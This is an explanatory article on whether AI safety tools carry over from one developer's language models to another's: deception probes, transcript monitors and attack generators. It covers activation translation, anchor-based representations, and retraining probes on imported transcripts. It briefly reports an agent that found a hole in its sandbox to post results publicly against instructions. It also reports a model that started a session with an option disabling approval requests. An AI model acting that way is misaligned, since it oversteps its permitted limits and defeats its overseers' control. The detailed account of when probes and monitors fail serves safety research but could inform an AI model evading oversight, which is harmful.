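# Do safety tools built on one developer's AI models work on another's?

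## What safety tools learn from a developer's own models

Companies that build large language models also build tools to check them. Some of these tools read the numbers inside a model as it runs, some read the text it produces, and others write inputs meant to make it misbehave. A company usually develops a tool on its own models, called the tool's home models. It may also want to use the tool on external models, which other organisations made, to compare a competitor's product with its own or to check a downloaded model before building on it. Outside evaluators have to judge many developers' models with one set of tools. The problem of transfer is whether a tool still works on external models.

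Suppose a laboratory has three safety tools that work well on its own models. A deception probe reads a model's internal state and estimates whether the model is lying. A text monitor flags suspicious transcripts of the model's work. An attack generator writes inputs that try to get the model to break its rules. A rival then publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and inspect, and a customer asks the laboratory whether it is safe to use. The monitor and the attack generator will work with the new model right away, since they only exchange text. The probe may not run at all. If none of the tools finds a problem, the laboratory still has to work out whether the rival's model is well behaved or misbehaves in ways the tools can't detect.

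### How the tools work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every vector with some arithmetic that mixes in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are called the model's activations. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The individual numbers take on their roles during training, without anyone assigning them meanings, and the vectors carry information about much more than the next word.

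A probe is a small classifier that looks for one piece of that information. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write out the simplest kind. For a text of *n* tokens the probe computes

score = (1/*n*) × (**w**·**x**₁ + **w**·**x**₂ + … + **w**·**x**ₙ)

where **x**₁ is the activation of the first token at one chosen layer, and **w** is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The developer runs many labelled texts through the model, some harmful and some harmless, and adjusts **w** until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. In use, a score above a chosen threshold triggers a block or an alert. Probes are cheap because the model has computed the activations anyway.

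A deception probe needs examples of deception to train on. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) use a common method to produce them. They put statements of fact after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to deceive, and cut off the last five words of each statement. They then train a classifier to distinguish the two conditions using the model's activations on the last five remaining tokens, and set the threshold so that the probe flags only 1% of ordinary, innocent replies.

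Monitors work on text, and the usual monitor is a second language model with written instructions. Cooney and his co-authors gave GPT-5.5 Pro the whole transcript, including the reasoning the monitored model wrote before its answer. They asked how confident it was, from 0 to 10, that the model had lied, and counted 8 or more as a lie. Nobody trained GPT-5.5 Pro for this task, so any tailoring to particular models is in its instructions and the cut-off. A guard classifier is a model that a developer has trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. The developer's own models can be used at several points in such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, describes a probe that reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and learns from labels produced by another Claude-based classifier.

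An attack generator is trained by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). It receives a scenario and a goal, such as getting an agent to leak simulated private data. It drafts an attack, tries it on a defending model, revises it based on what the defender did, and earns a reward if the final version works. The defenders train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting. In the main training run, they included OpenAI's most robust models up to GPT-5.5. The attacks are text or images. They can be poisoned web pages or emails, or jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse.

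The tools differ in the access they need. White-box access covers a model's weights and activations, while black-box access covers only its inputs and outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, divide the range between them into steps: first the reply text, then the probabilities the model gave to words, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output end. A probe needs the hidden layers. A monitor or an attack generator can work from the reply text alone, though GPT-Red often had the word probabilities as well. Unless the weights are public, the developer decides how much access an outsider gets.

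### Why the data come from home

An outsider would lack some of the data Google used to train its probes. Kramár and his co-authors wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Security experts supplied the attack prompts, and another company could hire experts too. But the harmless examples included real coding and chat traffic from Google products, with personal details removed, and data that Google had used to train Gemini. Synthetic data can also come from a developer's own models. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built probes for Claude 3 Sonnet using roughly 70,000 training prompts, all written by Claude 3.5 models.

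Records of real misbehaviour are even harder to obtain. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. Staff turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. When they replayed some of the original situations, the monitor caught considerably more than the old safeguards, and staff judged everything it missed to be low severity. A competitor could copy the monitor's design but could not repeat this check, because the incidents are in OpenAI's logs. Such incidents are also rare. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports about 1,000 moderate alerts from tens of millions of monitored runs, and none at the highest severity.

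Developers also have their models' checkpoints, the copies saved at successive stages of training, so they can test an attacker against earlier and later versions of the same model. They can read reasoning that they withhold from customers. OpenAI says in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that these hidden traces give its internal attacker "an asymmetric advantage" over outside ones.

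An open-weight release removes only one of these obstacles, by letting anyone compute the model's activations. Cooney and his co-authors computed them for 31 open-weight models, the largest with a trillion parameters. The developer still keeps the logs and incident records, and usually the checkpoints.

Even a model's own developer struggles to get trustworthy labels for deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently call strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A model told to lie may be playing a part. Some prompts seem to change what the model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. A model trained to deceive on cue may have learned something closer to a reflex. The label therefore depends on the model as well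 as on the words. The same false sentence can be a lie from a model that knows the answer and an honest mistake from one that doesn't, which is why Cooney's team kept only the trivia questions that each model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie.

### What might transfer

Bakker and Louizos (2026) use "transfer" in a strict sense in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They fit a probe on a source model, apply it to a target model without changing its weights, and measure whether it still predicts what the target does.

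A laboratory that can't move its fitted probe to a rival's model might still reuse its labelled examples. It would run the old texts through the rival's model, collect the new activations and fit a new probe to the old labels. These examples are off-policy because people or other models wrote them, whereas on-policy examples are written by the model being probed. The old labels are fairly safe to reuse when they describe the text, as with a request for bomb-making instructions, but much less so when they describe the writer's state of mind.

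A procedure for building a safety tool may work on another developer's model even if the original examples don't. The laboratory then reuses the procedure (how to prompt for lies, which answers to discard, how to pick a layer and a threshold) and generates everything else anew on the target model. Success of this kind doesn't show that the finished tool transfers. Cooney and his co-authors tested their detectors on models from many developers, but they fitted every trainable detector separately for each model, and even for each fine-tuned variant. Their results are therefore evidence about procedures and leave open whether a probe trained on one of those models would work on another.

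If a probe finds no lies in the developer's own model, that may be good evidence of honesty, provided the developer has seen the probe catch lies in that model before. On another developer's model, the same conclusion needs separate support, even after a careful refit. Cooney's team trained Qwen models to conceal a behaviour and refitted the common deception probe to each one. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.85 on lies that a prompt had asked for. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so 0.5 is guessing.) A clean result from that probe would have been almost no evidence that those models were honest.

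### How an external model can differ

The most basic difference between models is in their internal coordinates. An activation in Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers and one in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, so a probe with 2,048 weights can't be multiplied with Llama's activations. Mistral-7B also has 4,096, so the multiplication works, but the seventeenth number in one model need not correspond to the seventeenth in the other. In *CHORD* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, several detectors transferred weakly to a new model family even though their input dimensions matched. Probes can become unreliable even on the same model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often made a frozen probe unreliable, while quantization, which stores the model's weights at lower precision, mostly did not.

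Models also differ in writing style and in how they lay out their reasoning. A monitor that relies on full reasoning traces has much less information when another company shows only the final answer. Even when the traces are visible, they may differ from those the monitor was trained on. For that reason, *OwlSight* (2026) tests its monitor for written reasoning on traces from Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash, two models absent from the monitor's training.

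Misbehaviour varies in kind and frequency, even between models from one company. OpenAI's long-running model had instructions to post some results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, so a monitor built only on their runs would have had no examples of this kind of escape.

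Finally, a safety tool can learn details of the software around the model, such as its tools, permissions and commands. In one of the minor incidents on OpenAI's list, a model started a second coding session with the option "--yolo", which turns off approval requests. A monitor could learn to treat that option as a warning sign, but this wouldn't help it monitor an agent whose software has no such option.

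### Measuring success

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Suppose a probe gives three lies the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. AUROC can show how much performance a tool loses when it is trained only on data from its developer's own models. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a system that predicts the outcome of an AI agent's run averaged an AUROC of 0.795 on a model it had not seen when it was trained on runs from one other model. With two models in training, the average rose to 0.835, and for models in the training set it was about 0.86.

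AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a detector in use needs one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags at that threshold. Anthropic's researchers calibrated their classifiers to a rate of 0.1% on ordinary chats, which means 1,000 mistaken refusals per million harmless conversations. At the same rate, ten million harmless agent runs would produce 10,000 false alarms, ten times the number of moderate alerts that OpenAI reported. Because production systems have to work at such low rates, Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable for them and use a version that concentrates on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The rate also depends on which harmless cases the detector is run on. The main probe in the Gemini study flagged 0.7% of everyday prompts but 6.7% of innocent questions about cybersecurity. The rate can shift again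 on a new model, which has different activations and users.

Researchers usually measure attack generators by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports 84% against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. Those percentages count scenarios in which an attack was found, so they rise with the number of attempts. An attack that works one time in twenty will succeed at least once in 64% of scenarios if the attacker gets twenty independent tries at each. Success rates counted this way are comparable only if the attackers had the same number of attempts.

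## Moving a probe from one model to another

For a single activation **h**, a linear probe computes the score

s = **w**·**h** + *b*

where *b* is a constant that sets where the score crosses zero. The weights **w** define a direction in the model's activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. A laboratory that wants to use its probe on a rival's open-weight model has to find out which direction plays the same role there, if any does.

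### Why the weights don't carry over

Suppose each activation in the laboratory's own model, A, consists of only two numbers. The first is high when the model reads a false statement, and the second tracks something unrelated, such as how formal the wording is. A false statement produces (2, 1) and an equally formal true one produces (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 0) and constant −1 separates them by scoring the false statement +1 and the true one −1.

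Model B does the same computations as A with its axes turned through 90 degrees. Every activation (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B, and B's later layers are turned to match, so the two models write identical text. In B the false statement produces (−1, 2) and the true one (−1, 0). A's probe gives −2 for both because it now measures formality with the sign reversed. If the alarm threshold is zero, the probe passes both statements as true, and nothing in its output shows that it has stopped working. B still represents truth as clearly as A does, and a probe with weights (0, 1) and the same constant would give +1 for the false statement and −1 for the true one, as A's probe did in A.

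The example also shows why researchers can't compare concepts by comparing probe weights. The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The working probes for A and B have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0 even though they detect the same concept equally well. With thousands of dimensions, unrelated axes should give a cosine near 0. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero (one divided by the square root of 4,096).

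*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) compared probes for seven models in this way and described each model as having its own detection direction. Mitra has since added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. Even sound measurements would only have shown that the models use different axes.

### Detectors on a model they were not trained on

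Real models are not exact rotations of each other, so researchers have to measure how badly a probe fails. The pilot study in *CHORD* tested hallucination detectors, which predict whether a model's answer is wrong, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B. These models' activations all have the same length, so a detector trained on one could run on the other two without conversion. The researchers took up to 1,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks, covering factual questions, conversation, mathematics, code and tool use. They trained three published types of detector on a fifth of the examples and tested them on the rest. All three types did well on the model they were trained on but performed close to chance on the others. In a further test on five pairs of models, a small neural network trained on one model's raw activations had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 on the other.

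Changing the model family seems to have hurt these detectors more than changing the subject matter. When the researchers kept the model fixed, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, the ordinary detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.68. When the model family changed instead, they averaged 0.50 to 0.52. The training sets also differed between the two experiments, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.

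### Translating the activations

If the main obstacle is a change of axes, the laboratory can try to undo it. It runs the same ordinary prompts through both models and records a pair of activations for each prompt, **h**_A from its own model and **h**_B from the rival's. When the two models split text into different tokens, it can use the last token of each prompt, by which point both models have read everything. It then looks for the matrix *M* and the vector **c** that best turn B's activations into A's, by making this sum as small as possible:

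Σ ‖*M***h**_B + **c** − **h**_A‖²

This is ordinary least squares, and the result is an affine map. The matrix can rotate, stretch and skew the space, and the vector shifts it. In the two-dimensional example, three prompts are enough to determine the map, as long as their activations don't lie on one line. The fitted map sends (x, y) to (y, −x), which turns (−1, 2) back into (2, 1). For two models whose activations each have 4,096 numbers, the map has nearly 17 million entries, and the laboratory needs at least 4,097 pairs of activations to determine them.

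Finally, the laboratory applies its old probe to the translated activation. Rearranging the formula shows what this amounts to:

**w**·(*M***h**_B + **c**) + *b* = (*M*ᵀ**w**)·**h**_B + (**w**·**c** + *b*)

The right-hand side is another linear probe on B, with weights *M*ᵀ**w** and a new constant. Translating the probe instead of retraining it is attractive because the laboratory needs no labelled examples from B.

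Least squares always returns some map, so the map's quality has to be tested. Model stitching does this by running a text through the early layers of one model, translating the activations, and passing them to the later layers of a second model. If the translation loses important information, the combined model gets worse at predicting the next token. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for a small and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families. They trained the maps in both directions together, with an extra penalty when translating an activation to the other model and back did not recover the original.

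Stitching from the small model into the large one raised the prediction loss above the large model's own by 11% for GPT-2, 27% for Pythia and 39% for Gemma-2. In the other direction, the loss rose by 8% to 17% above the small model's own. For Gemma-2, the loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28. Because the loss is an average of negative log-probabilities, this means the stitched model typically gives the correct next token about 40% as much probability as the large model does. Some increase is unavoidable when a weaker model does the first half of the computation, but the small Gemma model has a loss of only 2.52 on its own, so the map accounts for a good part of the increase.

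A map between two models' activations has to preserve much less for a probe to work than for next-token prediction to work. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia-70M and applied them to translated activations from Pythia-160M. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M, which is the comparison that matters most here. But the conditions were about as easy as they could be, because one organisation trained both models on the same data, both models are tiny by current standards, and the labels describe the text rather than the model's goals.

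Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested translation between models from different developers, using seven Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. These form 42 ordered pairs, 30 of them between different families. Because models have different numbers of layers, a map must also specify which layers correspond. The usual rule is relative depth, which would pair layer 14 of a 28-layer model with layer 18 of a 36-layer one. Their method, MATCHA, learns the pairing. It reconstructs each layer of the probe's original model from a weighted mixture of all the new model's layers, passed through a feature map that all layers share. An attention mechanism recalculates the weights for each prompt. The learned pairings mostly followed relative depth, but each layer drew on several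 neighbouring layers, and using only one made the reconstruction clearly worse.

After training on about 1,000 ordinary instructions, MATCHA translated activations accurately enough to identify individual held-out prompts. The activation closest to the translated one belonged to the correct prompt 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 69% to 76% with relative-depth pairing.

The results for probes were more modest. Sudakov and colleagues trained linear probes on one model to predict whether it would get a trivia question wrong, then applied them to translated activations from another. With learned layer pairing, the average AUROC was 0.693 when the probe came from the model with more layers, 0.683 when both models had the same number, and 0.658 when the probe came from the model with fewer. Pairing layers by relative depth gave 0.664, 0.646 and 0.654, respectively. The 0.004 difference in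 the last case is smaller than the variation between training runs.

Whether 0.69 is a good score depends on what a probe trained directly on the new model would score. Translation would have lost almost none of the probe's advantage over guessing if that score were 0.70, but nearly half of it if the score were 0.85. The closest comparison, though a rough one, is *CHORD*, where ordinary detectors scored 0.64 to 0.68 when the benchmark changed but the model didn't. Wrong answers are hard to predict from activations even without switching models, so MATCHA's scores may be closer to the best achievable than they look. They are still far too low for a monitor that has to run at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

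Averages over 42 pairs also hide how much the results varied between pairs, and a laboratory couldn't have predicted from family or size which maps would work. Sudakov and colleagues used the same maps for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took the direction that suppresses refusals in one model, translated it and added it to another, then counted how often the second model complied with 387 harmful requests. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 90.5% of them when steered with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B complied with only 1.7% when steered with a direction from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is in the same family. MATCHA had the best average of the published methods in the comparison, but it scored highest on only 10 of the 42 pairs.

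Translation has another problem that better maps wouldn't fix. Least squares fits the map to predict model A's activation on the same prompt, so with a perfect map, A's probe would give the result for A, not B. As with reused labels, this does no harm if the probe detects a property of the text, but it matters a great deal if the probe detects a state of the model. The two models make different mistakes on trivia questions, so a perfect translation would predict A's mistakes when the laboratory wants to know about B's. Similarly, if B lies on some of the fitting prompts and A answers them honestly, the map is fitted to translate B's lies into honest activations. The laboratory can reduce this risk by fitting the map on prompts where it expects both models to behave alike, but then the fitting data won't include the behaviour that the probe is meant to catch.

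### Descriptions that don't depend on the axes

An activation map works in only one direction between two particular models, so a laboratory that checks many models needs many maps. The laboratory could instead describe every activation in terms that mean the same thing in any model, and train one probe on those descriptions.

Relative representations do this with a fixed list of texts called anchors. The laboratory runs the anchors through each model and describes any new activation **h** by its cosines with the anchors' activations **a**₁ to **a**ₘ in that same model:

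r(**h**) = (cos(**h**, **a**₁), cos(**h**, **a**₂), …, cos(**h**, **a**ₘ))

With 48 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 48 numbers, however many it had originally. Rotating a model's axes turns **h** and the anchors together and leaves the angles between them unchanged, so models A and B from the earlier example would get identical descriptions. Doubling the length of every activation in a model also leaves the angles unchanged. The angles do change if one model stretches some directions more than others or shifts all its activations to one side, and real models can differ in both ways. Bakker and Louizos build their portable monitors on this technique.

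*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) makes the strongest claim that probes can be moved between models. It studied deception probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, three small models from different developers. Nyoma collected an honest answer and a lie from each model on 24 facts, converted the activations into cosine similarities with 48 neutral anchor prompts, and trained a probe on each model. When tested on the other two models without retraining, the probes had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98 across the six combinations, with a mean of 0.933. If this held up, a laboratory could train a lie detector on its own model and use it on anyone's open-weight model.

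The test set has only 24 lies, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by about 0.04. A bigger problem is that the lies and the honest answers came from different kinds of prompt. Nyoma got the lies by asking the model to play a fiction game in which the true answer was wrong, and the honest answers by asking the question directly. A probe could separate the two by detecting role-play or a longer prompt, without detecting deception.

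Nyoma tested both possibilities. The test of the first used a second set of lies, from a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one game and tested on the other, in a different model, averaged 0.821, well above chance, so the original wording can't explain everything. But both prompts set up a game in which the model is supposed to say false things, so a probe for "I am playing a game" would also pass this test.

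The second check padded the honest prompts with a few dozen tokens of neutral filler to make them as long as the lying ones. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. In the other four of the six combinations among the three models, all involving Phi-3, transfer collapsed or inverted. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than almost every lie. Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the filler, so the padding itself may have caused the failure, but Nyoma treats the question as unresolved.

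Another of Nyoma's experiments makes the role-play explanation more plausible. Nyoma took the average difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen and added it to the model while it answered questions honestly. If this direction represented deception, one might expect believable false answers, but the model gave none in eight attempts. At high strength, the result was what Nyoma calls "fiction-mode text", with "Harmony" in place of Mercury and "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Nyoma concludes that deception can be detected in the activations but can't be induced by changing them. A direction that mostly represents fiction would also be expected to produce this output. Smith and his co-authors' warning that a model told to lie may be playing a part applies fully here. *Rift* is reasonable evidence that Qwen and SmolLM2 share some difference between instructed lying and plain answering,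 but weak evidence for a lie detector that can be moved between models.

*CHORD* also relies on relations between activations, but it compares activations within a single answer and uses no anchors. A simple first version, built by hand, measures the distance between the activations of two tokens in an answer and gives less weight to tokens far apart in the text. It uses these weights to average the answer's activations into one summary vector, and a detector is trained on the summaries. On the five pairs of models where raw activations gave 0.47 to 0.52, the summaries gave 0.62 to 0.67. Adding relations between layers, and between blocks of numbers within an activation, raised this to between 0.69 and 0.73.

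The full system learns which relations to use. It first spreads each model's activations over a vector of a common length, filling the gaps with zeros, and cuts the vector into blocks. It then builds a graph with one node for every combination of layer, token and block. Each link records how far apart two nodes are and how similar their contents are. A neural network passes information along the links and condenses the graph into one score. To prepare the detector for unknown models, training repeatedly sets aside one of the source models and favours changes that also improve detection on that model. The nodes still contain raw activations, so a change of axes can still affect the detector, which has to learn to handle such changes from the variety of its source models.

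The main test covered eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. The detector was trained on two families and tested on the third. The table shows AUROCs averaged over all eight models and seven benchmarks.

| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| *CHORD*, full system | Activations, labelled answers from two other families | 0.80 |
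| Without training on set-aside models | Same | 0.73 |
| Without the learned relations | Same | 0.71 |
| InterrogateLLM | Checks whether the question can be recovered from the answer | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | Samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | The probabilities the model gave to its own words | 0.65 |
| Four ordinary trained detectors | Activations, labelled answers from two other families | 0.50–0.52 |

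The full system came first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. This is the best evidence so far that a detector trained on some developers' models can work on another developer's model without any labelled examples from that model. Semantic entropy requires no training and needs only sampled text, so a laboratory can use it even on a rival's closed model. Most transferred detectors do worse than semantic entropy. The full system beats it by about 0.10, but needs labelled answers from several models and full access to activations. Without either of its two main components, the system is roughly level with InterrogateLLM, another training-free method. On the coding benchmark, the full system's lead over InterrogateLLM was only 0.04.

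The researchers tested new models and new benchmarks separately, but a laboratory examining an unfamiliar model would usually face both at once. Hallucination is also easier to probe for than deception in one respect, because anyone with the correct answers can label thousands of examples from every source model.

### Do models share a geometry?

All these methods assume that different models arrange the same content in similar ways. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption more precisely. It claims that if two models have the same tokenizer and training data, some affine map approximately converts the activations at a suitable layer of one into those at a suitable layer of the other.

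Their argument starts from a universal set of features that the training data contain. Let **u**(x) be the vector that describes a text x in terms of all of them. Each model is too small to keep everything, so it keeps a projection of **u** onto fewer dimensions:

**h**_A = *P*_A **u**(x) + **b**_A and **h**_B = *P*_B **u**(x) + **b**_B

The translation from B to A subtracts **b**_B, reconstructs as much of **u** as B has kept, and projects the result with *P*_A. Each step is affine, so the whole translation is too. In support, Bello and colleagues report that feature directions extracted from Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B are close to linear transformations of each other, much closer than random matrices of the same size. They also found that steering directions from a small model kept their effect in a larger model of the same family.

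Under the same equations, *P*_A removes any feature that the rival's model keeps but the laboratory's model has dropped, so the old probe can't respond to it after translation. However good the map is, a translated probe therefore can't detect a form of misbehaviour that has no counterpart in the laboratory's model. The hypothesis also requires a shared tokenizer and shared training data. Related models from one company often meet this condition, but models from competing companies usually don't.

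Huh and colleagues proposed a broader idea in 2024, the platonic representation hypothesis. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the claim that sufficiently capable models converge toward shared representations of high-level concepts. The reasoning is that texts and images all reflect the same world, so models that get better at predicting them should come to organise them in similar ways, whoever built the models.

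A common way to test for such convergence is mutual nearest-neighbour similarity. For each of *n* inputs, one finds the *k* other inputs with the most similar activations in model A, does the same in model B, and counts how many appear on both lists:

similarity = (1/*nk*) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|

The result is 1 if the lists always match. *CHORD* applied this to 5,000 questions with ten neighbours each. Random lists would have scored 0.002. The raw activations scored 0.03 to 0.11, or 15 to 55 times chance, so the models share some structure, but on average their lists shared at most about one neighbour in ten. Part of the difference may arise because each model was processing its own answer to the question rather than a common text.

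These are the same kind of raw activations on which detectors transferred no better than guessing. The two results are compatible because nearest neighbours depend only on distances and angles within each model. A change of axes preserves those but makes a probe useless. Evidence that two models have similar geometry is therefore a reason to try translating a probe between them, but it doesn't suggest that the probe will work untranslated.

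Poppi and colleagues tested whether the common structure includes a safety concept. They gave a language model 1,000 pairs of prompts, each describing the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version, and averaged the differences between the activations to get a safety direction. They then fitted a map from the language model to an image generator's text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. They fitted it only on harmless texts, 27,000 of them from Wikipedia articles and photo captions. They added the translated direction to the encoder's activations and measured how often the generator produced sexual, violent or other unsafe images on 4,703 risky prompts. The table gives these rates for directions taken from Llama-3.1-8B and for two controls, a random direction and a native one computed in the image generator's own encoder from unsafe examples.

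| Image generator | No steering | Random direction | Native direction | Translated, ridge map | Translated, rotation-only map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% | 12.4% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 17.1% | 8.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 0.2% |

The two Flux generators provide the clearest evidence. A random direction did almost nothing on them, while the direction translated with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large entries) came within three percentage points of the native one. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, random directions also cut unsafe output sharply, so some of the effect there comes simply from disturbing the encoder. The very low rates in the last column also came with lower image quality. On Z-Image-Turbo, the rotation-only map more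 than doubled a standard measure of how far generated images depart from a reference set, from 31.7 to 73.5, so it suppressed unsafe images partly by degrading images in general.

The transfer is also less of a leap than going from language to images would suggest, because the steered encoders themselves process text. Steering also requires less precision than detection, since a roughly correct direction can still make most images safer, while a probe has to rank individual cases correctly. Even so, the Flux results show that harmless text can be enough to transfer a safety-related direction from one developer's model to another's.

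Whether the same approach would work for deception depends on how the concept relates to ordinary text. Least squares minimises the average error over the fitting prompts, and a rare concept contributes almost nothing to that average. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and a deceptive intention shifts an activation by one unit in one fitting prompt out of 10,000. A map that erased this shift would increase its average squared error by 0.0001, a millionth of the variance, so its reconstruction scores would barely change. If the fitting prompts never vary along the relevant direction, ridge regression maps that direction to zero, and the translated probe gives honest and deceptive activations the same score.

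Probes for violence and nudity are probably easier to move, since encyclopedia articles cover wars and anatomy, and a map fitted on them has to place those subjects correctly. Deception probes might also be easier to move if models represent deception using common components, such as representing a statement as false while asserting it. But if a particular model's scheming has its own direction, which hardly varies in everyday text, a map fitted on benign prompts may not preserve it.

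Nearest-neighbour similarity has the same weakness, because an input's closest neighbours depend mostly on large differences such as topic and format. In *CHORD*, features built from relations between layers had similarity scores of 0.10 to 0.24 and transferred with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.60. Features built from relations within single activations had lower scores, 0.07 to 0.21, but transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67.

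## Retraining a detector on a new model with examples collected elsewhere

If a laboratory can download a rival's weights, it can run its old labelled texts through the rival's model and train a new probe on the resulting activations. This avoids translating between the two models' representations, and the new probe can use features that the laboratory's own model lacks.

Suppose the laboratory has 1,000 transcripts, half of them deceptive. It formats each one for the rival's model and runs the model on it without generating any new text. It saves the activations at several layers and averages them over the tokens of the answer. It then fits one logistic regression per layer on 700 transcripts, chooses the best layer using another 150, and measures the AUROC on the last 150. It uses harmless transcripts, preferably ones that the rival's model wrote, to set the detection threshold.

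Fitting the probe takes little compute. With 4,096 numbers per activation, the probe has 4,097 parameters, which an ordinary computer can find in seconds, and the model has to process each text only once. However, Kramár and colleagues found that training on long contexts took over ten times as much compute as training on short ones, while probes trained only on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

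Real examples of the new model misbehaving are much scarcer than instructed ones. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, collected 2,979 deceptive answers from Llama-3.1-8B for a test set, but the model gave only 271 of them without being told to deceive. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 122 out of 2,928. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to lie. A judge model scored the answers for fabrication from 0 to 100, and they averaged 6, compared with 93 when the prompt told Llama to fabricate. Luikham also planned to study distortion, but had trouble getting the model to distort spontaneously.

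### Lies that another model wrote

The rival's model didn't write the laboratory's transcripts, so they are off-policy for it. That doesn't always matter, because a model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, whoever wrote it. If the rival's model would have told exactly the same lie, reading the transcript produces the same activations as writing it, provided the transcript includes any reasoning that came before the answer.

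Retraining on transcripts from another model can go wrong when the rival's model wouldn't have told the lie. Suppose a sales assistant in the transcript claims that a used car was never in an accident, and the rival's model would have mentioned the accident. As the answer begins, the model is in the state that precedes an honest answer. A few words later, it is processing a false sentence in its own turn, which it may represent as a mistake, part of a role, or simply false. The example is labelled "deceptive", but the model may contain nothing like an intention to deceive. A probe fitted to these activations could learn to recognise false statements and still miss lies of omission.

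Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes trained on answers written by others work on a model's own answers. Their prompts contain a sensitive fact, which the answer either discloses or hides. People or leading commercial models wrote one set of answers, and the model under test wrote its own truthful and deceptive answers to the same prompts. Probes trained on the outside answers had AUROCs above 0.98 on more outside answers, but they raised many more false alarms on the model's own. For Llama-3.1-8B, at thresholds low enough to catch nearly all lies, they flagged more than half of the model's own truthful answers. For the 70B model, probes trained on its own answers raised few false alarms on those answers until the threshold was set to catch more than 90% of lies.

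Hollinsworth and colleagues think style explains part of this, because the outside answers are shorter and follow instructions better. The best scores came from probes trained and tested on other writers' lies, so the model itself wasn't lying. A high AUROC on imported transcripts therefore shows that a probe can detect deceptive text, but it isn't evidence that the probe would detect the model's own deception.

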